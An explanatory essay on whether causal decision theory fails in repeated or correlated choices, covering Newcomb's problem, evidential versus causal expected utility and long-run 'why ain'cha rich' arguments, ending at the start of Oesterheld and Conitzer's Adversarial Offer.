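# Does causal decision theory fail in repeated choices with correlated decisions?

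## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of computing expected value

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value, treating as fixed whatever the act cannot influence. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should rank each act by how well they should expect things to go given that they perform it. The two theories agree about most decisions, because an act is usually evidence of a good outcome only when it helps cause that outcome. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

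According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish the two theories. Its critics' persistent complaint is that people who follow it will lose money repeatedly, and sometimes with certainty, when their choices are correlated with a predictor's forecast, with the choices of people like them, or with their own later choices. The critics' arguments differ in what they mean by "repeatedly" and what they count as losing, and how much they damage CDT depends on both.

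### The puzzle and the dominance argument

The disagreement grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all this, and the choice will not change what is in the boxes.

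One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reason that taking both boxes leaves the player $1,000 better off whether or not the million is there. If it is, the player gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, the player gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

Reasoning by cases can go badly wrong. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, gives an example in which a man in a car park tells a moviegoer that he will leave her windshield alone for $10 and smash it otherwise. She has excellent reason to believe him. She might reason that the windshield will end up either broken or whole, and that in either case she will be $10 richer if she doesn't pay. That is absurd, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and whether she pays determines whether she needs one.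 An argument by cases avoids this mistake only if the agent knows they cannot influence which case holds.

From here on, a "state" is a way things may be that matters to the outcome and that the agent's present act cannot influence. One act *causally dominates* another if it gives a better result in every state. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing because the player cannot change what is in the opaque box. Spencer and Wells think the dominance principle has exceptions even when it is restricted to states defined this way, including in some problems where settling on an act gives the agent reason to prefer a different one. They still endorse two-boxing, but for other reasons.

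### U and V

Both theories compute an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by a probability and adding up. They use different probabilities:

U(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × the value of doing a in s

V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s given a) × the value of doing a in s

U is causal expected utility, which an agent should maximise according to CDT. It uses P(s), the probability of the state before the agent takes the choice as evidence. V is evidential expected utility, which an agent should maximise according to EDT. It uses the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act.

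With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, V is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The theories also conflict when the predictor is much less accurate. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that V is higher for taking one box once the accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, while U is higher for taking both at any accuracy. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60 per cent everybody would take both. Neal doubts this and expects many people would still take only one.

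Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller sums, which make the arithmetic easier to follow. The player must take exactly one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"). If the predictor forecast L, box L contains $100 and box M contains $110. If the predictor forecast M, box L is empty and box M contains $10. The forecasts are 90 per cent reliable whichever box the player takes.

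| | Forecast was L | Forecast was M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take L | $100 | $0 | 90 |
| Take M | $110 | $10 | 20 |

The last column comes from the second formula. Given that the player takes L, there is a 90 per cent chance that the forecast was L, so V(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Given that the player takes M, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the forecast was L, so V(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. The player should therefore take L according to EDT.

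U is calculated with the unconditional probability p that the forecast was L. U(L) = 100p, and U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. U(M) is 10 higher than U(L) whatever p is, so according to CDT, the player should take M.

But p depends partly on the player's own opinion about what they will do, because that opinion is evidence about the forecast. Someone who gives probability m to taking M should give probability 0.9 − 0.8m to a forecast of L, which makes U(L) = 90 − 80m and U(M) = 100 − 80m. As m rises from 0 to 1, U(L) falls from 90 to 10 and U(M) falls from 100 to 20, so M always stays 10 ahead. A causalist who takes M therefore does so expecting about $20. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the same decline in a million-dollar version of the problem.

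### Why ignore a correlation?

Causalists set aside the information that L-takers usually find $100, and an everyday case shows why. Suppose that an oncoming cold gives people a taste for ginger tea the evening before they start to sneeze. Of those who drink the tea, 60 per cent wake up ill; of those who do not, 10 per cent. The tea is worth 1 to the drinker, a cold is worth −10, and the tea has no effect on colds. Then V is 1 − 6 = −5 for drinking the tea and −1 for going without, so maximizing V means refusing a pleasant drink because people who refuse it are more likely to stay well. But the infection causes both the taste for tea and the sneezing, and refusing the tea does nothing to the infection. U is therefore 1 higher for drinking, whatever the chance that the infection is already there. Lewis called the policy of maximizing V in such cases "managing the news", and others adopted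 the term.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if an earlier disposition of the player causes both the forecast and the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw it this way in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, with arrows from the disposition to the forecast and the act. Computing V means conditioning on the act, so one infers the disposition from the act and the forecast from the disposition. Computing U means treating the act as an outside intervention, which removes the arrow from the disposition to the act.

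They also describe how one would collect the data for each calculation, which is perhaps the clearest way to see the difference. To estimate V, which EDT uses, one need only watch players and record what they take and what they win. In Gallow's small game, the L-takers would average $90 and the M-takers $20. To estimate U, which CDT uses, one would run a randomised trial, assigning boxes to players by lot in a way the predictor could not foresee. The predictor's forecasts would then be the same on average for both groups, and the M group would win $10 more per player.

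Defenders of EDT have a good answer to the tea example. The drinker can feel the craving, which is already evidence of the illness. Among people who have the craving, those who drink are no likelier to be ill than those who abstain, so V favours the tea after all. This is the "tickle defense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Ellery Eells. It probably works for many everyday cases, but Gallow gives three reasons why it will not work for all of them: people cannot always detect their own beliefs and desires, they may not know how those turn into a choice, and they sometimes act without reflecting. The description of Newcomb's problem rules out this defense. Neal stipulates that nothing the player learns while deliberating should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy given either choice, and Gallow's 90 per cent figure likewise holds however the deliberation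 went.

So the clash is real, and causalists think it reflects badly on EDT. Gallow imagines an evidentialist choosing a box on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who has been allowed to look inside. Oliver begs for M, as he would whatever he had seen. The game's producers then offer to let him say what the boxes contain, and threaten to take $60 from him if the evidentialist refuses to listen. Listening is worth V(M) = 20, because M is the bigger prize once the contents are known and the evidentialist would take it. Refusing and taking L is worth 90 − 60 = 30. An evidentialist would therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to avoid hearing a truth that could only help him, so EDT has awkward consequences too, whatever CDT's troubles in repeated choice turn out to be.

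### Versions of causal decision theory

CDT has several classic formulations, by Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (jointly), David Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and James Joyce. They differ mainly over how much is settled about what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that, given some modest assumptions, they are equivalent when there is a settled fact about which outcome each act would produce. The single formula for U is enough for all of them here.

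A more consequential split concerns the slide in p. In Newcomb's problem it does no harm, because M stays ahead. In other problems the ranking itself flips as the agent makes up their mind, so that each act looks worse than an alternative once the agent has settled on it. Causalists have responded in different ways, and three versions of the theory matter for repeated choice:

- Orthodox CDT maximises U by the probabilities the agent has when choosing, with no further condition.
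- Versions that ask for stability favour a *ratifiable* act, one that still has the highest U once the agent is sure of choosing it, or have the agent keep revising their probabilities until deliberation settles.
- Gallow's version, and some others like it, compare options without using the agent's probabilities for their own acts. Gallow asks of each option how much better than its rival it would do on the supposition that the agent has chosen it, and prefers the option with the larger margin.

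Supporters of ratifiability disagree about its force. Some would forbid unratifiable acts outright, and others only when a ratifiable one is available.

All three versions recommend M in the small game. A player sure of taking M computes 20 for M and 10 for L, so M is ratifiable. A player sure of taking L computes 90 for L and 100 for M, so L is not. On Gallow's comparison, M has a margin of +10 and L a margin of −10. A critic who objects only to the choice of M is objecting to all three versions, while an argument that relies on a ranking that flips may apply to the orthodox theory but not to the other two.

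### Four things called "repeated choice"

In the simplest kind of repetition, the player faces the small game a thousand times, with a fresh forecast before each choice, and nothing done in one round affects any later one. A player who follows CDT therefore treats each round as a single play and takes M every time. Over the thousand rounds, M-takers collect about $20,000 and L-takers about $90,000. Critics have used this gap to argue against CDT from average returns.

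The analysis changes if past play affects later forecasts. Suppose there are two rounds, and the predictor forecasts the second choice by assuming that the player will repeat the first, with a 10 per cent chance of a slip. Taking L in the first round now costs $10 and raises the chance of a well-stocked second round from 10 to 90 per cent, which is worth $80. That gain is an effect of the act, so it counts in U, and a causalist will take L in round one and M in round two. CDT here recommends what looks like one-boxing, because the reputation it builds is worth more than it costs. Neal's conditions for a true Newcomb problem exclude this motive, which probably means that nobody may play twice. The motive can easily distort intuitions about repeated play, since nearly all the repeated dealings people know from life involve reputations.

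A sequential choice, by contrast, is one problem with two or more choice points, which the agent knows about from the start. For example, a buyer might decide on Monday whether to pay a fee to cancel an offer that will otherwise arrive on Tuesday. The relevant correlation may then be between the forecast and the Tuesday choice, and the Monday decision depends on what the buyer expects to do on Tuesday. An agent who predicts their own later choices and takes them as given when choosing now is a *sophisticated chooser*. Several of the strongest arguments against CDT concern sophisticated choosers who foresee the whole sequence and still do badly in it.

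Finally, many similar agents may each face the same choice once. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each of two isolated players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they think alike, one player's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's but does not cause it. Gibbard and Harper, and also Lewis, noticed that each twin therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other twin's act replaces the forecast. This version needs neither a predictor nor a second round. MacDermott and colleagues point out that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but computer programs can, because someone can run the same source code twice.

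### Four grades of failure

The arguments also differ in how badly the causalist is supposed to do. The mildest charge is that the causalist earns less on average than a rival. In the small game, M-takers average $20 against a rival's $90, but they lose nothing, since they start with no money and leave with some. Such a shortfall alone cannot refute a theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), though critical of CDT, acknowledges that for any decision theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following a different one, so no theory earns the most in every problem.

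An *expected loss* is more serious. The agent's average payoff is negative, as estimated by an observer who knows how good the predictor is, and the agent could have had zero by declining to play. Someone who pays a dollar for a box that the observer values at 75 cents has an expected loss of 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a practical worry that if another person gains what the agent loses, that person has a reason to set the situation up. A seller would have this reason, whereas nobody profits from offering a causalist Newcomb's boxes.

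A causalist can still dispute the observer's estimate, because it is the V of the purchase, and CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities belong in an expectation. The causalist cannot make this objection to a *sure loss*, which is a payoff certain to be worse than one the agent could have guaranteed. For example, the buyer takes a sure loss by paying a fee on Monday to escape an offer they could have turned down on Tuesday. Philosophers call a set of offers a *Dutch book* if each is acceptable to the agent when made but together they guarantee a loss.

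A sequence of choices can also be worse than another sequence in every state. This is weaker than a sure loss, because the better sequence need not guarantee any particular sum. In one of Gallow's cases, a player picks one of three boxes and then pays an assistant $60 to switch to another. The player then has an 80 per cent chance of ending up $60 down, a 10 per cent chance of ending up $160 down and a 10 per cent chance of ending up $40 ahead, so a loss is likely but not certain. However, they could have picked the final box at the start, which would have left them $60 better off under every possible forecast.

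This last failure should trouble causalists in particular. They argued against taking L because M beats it in every state, and here a series of choices that CDT recommends fails the same test. But the test may not apply to a series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causalists usually hold that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of them, and that a series is rational if each choice in it is.

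## Long-run averages: who ends up richer

The oldest complaint against CDT is that the people who follow it end up poorer. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reported the taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers like himself: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, turned the taunt into an argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out the steps of the version they published in 2012:

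1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational, using the further principle that if everyone knows one strategy will do better on average than another, it is rational to play the better one. Causalists accept the first two steps but deny that anything follows from them about which choice is rational.

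Over 100 independent rounds with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, a one-boxer can expect about $90 million and a two-boxer about $10.1 million. Each player's average per round will typically be within about $30,000 of its expected value, and the two expected values are $799,000 apart, so luck hardly matters. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, adds the condition that the players believe each round to be their only one and forget it afterwards. This rules out the concern for reputation that can lead even a causalist to take one box.

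In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow uses a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer to explain why an evidentialist thinks a thousand imaginary rounds bear on a single real one. The one-boxer argues that if a choice is rational once, it is rational every time one faces the same choice. Over many rounds, the average return almost certainly comes close to the expected return. Imagining the repetition therefore turns a gamble into a choice between two nearly certain results, which makes it easier to see which to prefer.

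Wells points out that this argument is circular if its premise is that a choice is rational just when it has the highest expected return, because "expected return" here is simply V. Wells therefore prefers to treat it as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers get richer than two-boxers, and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose better. This version doesn't presuppose EDT, but causalists can offer a different explanation of why one-boxers get richer.

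### Who was offered the million

Causalists say one-boxers end up richer because they had more money in front of them. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had made the same point in 1978, arguing that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Gallow lists James Joyce (1999) and Adam Bales (2018) among later philosophers who made this reply.

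Wells illustrates it with a game in which an observer looks at the player's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they are blue. Each month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and collects $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and collects $1,000. Blue ends up far richer, even though Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month for no reason and Green could not have done better. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a feature that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. People with the feature then have the million put in their opaque box, much as blue-eyed players do in Wells's game.

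Evidentialists can accept what Wells says about Blue and Green. The players know their own eye colour, so taking one box tells them nothing new about the contents, and EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem the players do not know what the scan showed, and their choice is evidence about it. The eye-colour game shows that a gap in average wealth can have nothing to do with good choices, but not that this is true of the gap in Newcomb's problem.

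Evidentialists already deny that the choice made by richer people must be the rational one. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, even when the player sees the million. Yet people disposed to leave the $1,000 are the ones who usually find the million. Some philosophers do defend leaving the $1,000, notably supporters of functional decision theory, who evaluate the output of the agent's whole decision procedure rather than the single act. If average wealth determined which choice was rational, evidentialists would have to agree with them.

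For contrast, Wells describes a case with a plain coin toss, in which a difference in wealth does reflect a difference in judgement. A distributor puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if a fair coin lands heads and a $4,000 bill if it lands tails. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. Both find the cheque equally often, so Dudley loses money only because he pays for a box he could have had for free.

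Ahmed has resisted the appeal to opportunity in two ways. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best in the player's actual situation but thinks this is irrelevant. Schwarz disagrees, because he takes practical rationality to be about making the best of one's actual situation. Ahmed's second argument, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), draws on the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force a choice on an agent but never has to, because the agent makes that choice unprompted. Many philosophers say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to make more than a thousand. This argument applies only to causalists who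 accept that description of Frankfurt cases.

Lewis did not expect the causalist reply to convert anybody. He looked for a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor announces that he will leave the million for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. No such game is possible. If taking one box is irrational by that standard, the million goes to people who take one box, so taking one box has a V close to $1,000,000 and is not irrational after all. The same contradiction follows if taking both boxes is irrational. If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they do not tie. An evidentialist can therefore never know, at the moment of choice, that only the irrational choice comes with riches, as a two-boxer does in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff.

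### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Lewis's proof leaves open whether evidentialists might still end up poorer over a series. In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play a long run of games, of which the Yankees win 90 per cent. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells a bettor whether their next bet will win or lose, but not which team it will be on. The bettor must then back one of the teams, on the terms below.

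| | If the bet wins | If the bet loses | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

An evidentialist who hears "you will win" backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and one on the Yankees pays $1. An evidentialist who hears "you will lose" also backs the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them loses $1 and one on the Yankees loses $2. The Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so the evidentialist loses on average 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's causalist holds that the bet cannot influence the game, keeps the probability of a Yankees win at 90 per cent, backs the Yankees, and gains on average 70 cents a game.

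Ahmed and Price make two objections. They argue that the average covers the wrong population of acts, and that the story is subtly incoherent.

Wells, who accepts that Arntzenius's argument fails, explains the trouble with the average by dividing the bettors according to what the predictor told them. Among those who heard "win", Red Sox backers make $2 and Yankees backers make $1. Among those who heard "lose", Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Red Sox backers do better in both groups. They do worse overall only because they hear "lose" nine times as often as "win", whereas Yankees backers hear "win" nine times as often as "lose". An evidentialist would rather back the Yankees before the predictor speaks and the Red Sox afterwards. The evidentialist's preferred bet is not the foreseeably worse one from either point of view.

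This defence of EDT looks much like the causalist's defence of two-boxing. The causalist divides players by what is in the boxes, finds that two-boxers do better in each group, and attributes their lower average winnings to how often they land in the group with less money in the boxes. The evidentialist makes the same argument but divides bettors by what the predictor announced. Unlike Newcomb's players, who don't know how much is in the boxes, the bettors know what the predictor told them.

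On the incoherence, Ahmed and Price draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone could coherently believe that causes can work backwards. A contrary bettor, who backs the Red Sox on hearing "win" and the Yankees on hearing "lose", would create a problem for the predictor. Whenever the Yankees are going to win the game, either prediction would be false, because "win" would lead to a losing bet on the Red Sox and "lose" to a winning bet on the Yankees. So a perfect predictor who always speaks can exist only if some bettors, such as this one, never turn up.

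The causalist's 70 cents is doubtful too, because it depends on the bettor having no opinion about which bet they will make. For a causalist who has heard "lose", backing the Yankees has the higher U only if the probability that the Yankees win is above two-thirds. But a bettor who knows that the bet will lose should think a Yankees win exactly as likely as a bet on the Red Sox. So the causalist can favour the Yankees only while thinking there is less than a one-third chance of backing them. Causalists who know their own habits therefore cannot settle on the Yankees after hearing "lose". Wells concludes that evidentialists and self-aware causalists would both pay a small fee, if they could, to silence the predictor for the whole series, and would then back the Yankees every time and end up equally rich.

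### Paying not to see a light

Wells wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and CDT's advice does not depend on what the agent expects to do. An obvious candidate is a Newcomb game in which the player can look inside the opaque box for free or pay not to look. Evidentialists would pay up to $799,000 not to look, for the same reason that the evidentialist choosing for Oliver gave up $60 to keep him quiet. But they would still end up at least as rich as causalists, so the game does not support the objection that evidentialists end up poorer.

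Wells therefore goes back to the coin toss, with its $6,000 cheque or $4,000 bill, and adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the player to pay, the predictor turns the light off. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. The player can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

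With a perfect predictor, V comes out as follows, leaving aside the $2,000 fee:

| | Before seeing the light | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | −$2,000 | +$3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | +$1,000 | +$2,667 | −$4,000 |

The middle column covers the case where the light is on. If the player buys, the predictor must have forecast buying, and with that forecast the light comes on only when the box holds the cheque, so the buyer is sure to clear $3,000. If the player takes the box for free, the predictor must have forecast that, and the light then comes on every time the box holds the cheque and half the time it holds the bill. The chance of the cheque is therefore two-thirds, and V is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about $2,667. By similar reasoning, buying is also better when the light is off. Wells finds the same ranking with a predictor who is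 right 99 per cent of the time.

An evidentialist who looks will therefore buy the box whatever the light shows, although buying is worth $3,000 less than taking it for free before the light is taken into account. The ranking in the table reverses for the same reason as in the baseball bets. Buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three-quarters of the time. Evidentialists who foresee this pay the $2,000 fee rather than look, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 a round on average. Causalists reason that buying wastes $3,000 whatever is in the box, so they look at the light, take the box for free whatever it shows, and gain $1,000 a round on average. The fair coin determines what is in the box in every case, so neither group gets better boxes on average.

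An evidentialist who could bind themselves at the start would commit to looking and then taking the box for free, because that plan has the highest V. But Wells argues that the inability to bind oneself cannot explain why one group is poorer than the other, since the causalists in his story cannot bind themselves either, and they do fine.

Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He derives four problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. As Weatherson explains the central complaint, the evidentialist knows at the first step that an evidentialist will choose at the second, and the causalist knows that a causalist will, so they start with different evidence about what looking at the light will lead to. Isaacs and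 Levinstein (2024) agree with Ahmed on this in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, although they oppose EDT.

Weatherson is not persuaded, because the players in Newcomb's problem also differ in what they believe. The confirmed one-boxer expects the box to be full, while the confirmed two-boxer expects it to be empty. If such differences undermine the comparison, they also undermine the original argument against CDT.

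Ahmed can still distinguish the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, the V of taking one box is $900,000 whoever is choosing. In Wells's game, the V of looking at the light is −$2,000 for a self-aware evidentialist and $1,000 for a self-aware causalist, so the same first step offers them different prospects. Wells could answer that the prospects differ only because the evidentialist will make an expensive choice later. It is hard to settle whether that counts as a feature of the situation or a fault in EDT without already having a view about EDT.

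### Coins and signals

Weatherson devised a game to avoid this dispute. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A nearly perfect predictor has not seen the coin but has already forecast the player's plan, meaning what the player would announce on heads and what on tails. The predictor hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If the forecast was the same announcement either way, or the announcement comes as a surprise, the predictor guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

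| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces Up on heads, since the worst result of Up is 40 and the best result of Down is 0. The theories disagree on tails. If the predictor forecast Up on tails as well, the announcement is no help and the guess is random, so Up is worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34 and Down is worth (0 + 44)/2 = 22. If the predictor forecast Down on tails, announcing Up leads to a guess of heads and a payoff of 40, while announcing Down leads to a correct guess of tails and a payoff of 44.

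Evidentialists trust the forecast to be right, so they compare 34 for Up with 44 for Down and announce Down. They get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up because Up beats Down by 12 on the supposition that the player has chosen Up (34 against 22), while Down beats Up by only 4 on the supposition that the player has chosen Down (44 against 40). Gallow's followers always announce Up, so the predictor learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. Gallow's followers average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

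The game does not show that causalists in general get richer than evidentialists, because causalists disagree about cases like the choice on tails. Weatherson counts four families of views that causalists have defended about such cases, and on one of them the player should go Down, as the evidentialist does. Orthodox CDT recommends Up if the player's probability that the predictor forecast Up on tails is above one-quarter, and Down if it is lower.

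It does show how little an average may have to do with the choice in dispute. If we replace the 400 with an unknown x, Gallow's followers average (108 + x)/4, while evidentialists still average 42. The causalists are therefore richer if x is above 60 and poorer if it is below. But x is a payoff for heads, when everybody announces Up anyway (so long as x is positive). It has no bearing on what to announce on tails, the only thing the two theories disagree about.

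Evidentialists fall behind on heads, where they get 40 and Gallow's followers average 220 for making the same announcement. The predictor knows that an evidentialist would have said Down on tails, so Up reveals that the coin landed heads. On tails, evidentialists do better, with 44 against 34. An evidentialist might fairly protest that the loss on heads is a penalty for being a certain kind of person and has nothing to do with the choice at hand, but two-boxers say the same about the empty box. Weatherson concludes only that evidentialists cannot coherently use average riches as an argument against CDT. He does not take the game as an argument against EDT.

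### Choosing a theory for everybody

People who happen to follow different theories may also differ in other ways, which can make comparisons between them misleading. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, instead measures a theory by the average payoff in the population if a policymaker made everyone adopt it. The analysis uses structural equation models, which express each variable as a function of its causes and independent chance factors.

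Sjölander's results depend on two assumptions. The first is that people have correct estimates of whatever quantities their theory tells them to use. The second is that a decision theory affects a person's payoff only through the act it leads them to choose. If both hold, CDT does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including EDT. The proof is short and relies mostly on the second assumption. Under that assumption, making everyone adopt a theory has the same effect as making everyone perform the act it picks, and CDT by definition picks the act that would have the best average effect if everyone performed it.

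Even then, Sjölander's "personal decision theory" outperforms CDT. It tells agents to choose the act that would do the most for them in particular, and no theory does better under the same assumptions. Suppose smoking is better for 60 per cent of people and abstaining is better for the other 40 per cent, and the better option is worth 1 to each person and the worse option 0. Well-informed causalists who go by the population average would all smoke, for an average of 0.6. If everyone knew which option was better for them and chose it, the average would be 1.

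On the usual reading, Newcomb's problem does not satisfy the second assumption. If the predictor can detect how a player reasons, making someone a causalist changes the forecast as well as the act, and the forecast determines whether there is a million in the box. Sjölander models this with an arrow from the player's decision theory to the prediction, and acknowledges that the optimality result no longer applies. Which theory gives the higher average then depends on how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing in a population of causalists than in a population of evidentialists. CDT does better only if that difference is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point.

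If the forecasts stayed 90 per cent accurate after the change of theory, the difference would be 80 percentage points. The causalists would average $101,000 and the evidentialists $900,000, as in the original argument. If the predictor relied only on something the policy did not affect, such as age, the difference would be zero. The second assumption would then hold, and the causalists would average $1,000 more than the evidentialists. Randomising might beat both policies. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing only for players who are at least 50 per cent likely to take both boxes. Players who randomised and took both boxes 49 per cent of the time would average $1,000,490.

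So the theorems don't vindicate two-boxing. But the evidentialists' success on this measure doesn't refute CDT either, because the policymaker acts before the predictor does and can still affect the forecasts, whereas Newcomb's player chooses after the prediction. A causalist policymaker would make everyone a one-boxer. Schwarz notes that everyone agrees you should become a one-boxer if you can decide before the prediction what kind of chooser to be.

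### Which players to compare

Most of these disputes are about which people have faced "the same choice". Ahmed groups players by the information they have when they choose, and on that grouping one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz groups them by everything relevant that is outside their control, including what is in the opaque box, and then two-boxers do better. Ahmed objects that causalists cannot justify their grouping without assuming their own theory. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed can't justify his without assuming EDT. This seems right, so average winnings alone cannot settle the matter.

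Who comes out ahead can even depend on the unit of counting. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a prisoner, John, whose captors will torture him if a fair coin lands tails and release him if it lands heads. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and his captors erase his memory between them. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin lands tails and 10 per cent if it lands heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

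Suppose there are 200 such prisoners, with 100 tails among them. If none of them pays, they see a red light 200 times, and 180 of those sightings are by people who will be tortured. If they all pay, there are 218 red sightings, 189 of them by people who will be tortured. From the point of view of someone looking at a red light, paying therefore lowers the probability of torture from 90 per cent to about 87 per cent, and an evidentialist who dreads torture enough will pay. (The exact probabilities depend on how one should reason about which round it is, but Isaacs and Levinstein give a variant, with bright and dim lights, on which the main views agree.) But the captors torture 100 prisoners either way. Paying lowers the percentage of sightings followed by torture only because it adds false alarms, and the payers end up with less money and no less torture. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that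 one can run Ahmed and Price's four steps against EDT here, with "not paying" in place of "one-boxing".

To make the long-run comparison fair, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue proposes comparing both choices within the run of boxes that a person should expect given their own choice. This works for Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing earns $1,000 more per round than one-boxing in both the run a two-boxer should expect and the run a one-boxer should expect. It does not work for a game with two doors, where the predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the player to leave shut and is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who opens the black door should expect to average $20 per round, when opening the white one instead would have averaged $80. The same is true of someone who opens the white door, so the test makes both choices irrational. Gallow's causalist eventually decides that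 rational choosers are marked out by the wealth they create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. This lets causalists connect riches to rationality, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the point is to end up with the money.

An average is good evidence about a rule of choice when people who follow different rules meet the same circumstances equally often, as Watson and Dudley do. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow different rules meet different circumstances, so the average shows only which kind of chooser it would have been more profitable to be before the forecast. That is useful to anyone who can still change which kind of chooser they are, but it doesn't show what a player already facing the boxes should take. This defence of causal decision theory depends, however, on other players having been offered boxes with more money in them. Causalists couldn't use it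 if they lost money in circumstances that were the same for everyone.

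## A single offer on which causal decision theory expects to gain and loses on average

Everyone who faces Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer can break even by walking away, but a causalist stays and pays for a box that on average returns less than its price. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. A buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer to leave. Buyer and seller both believe that her forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she cannot foresee. After subtracting the price, the buyer's payoffs are:

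| | Forecast was B1 | Forecast was B2 | Forecast was neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

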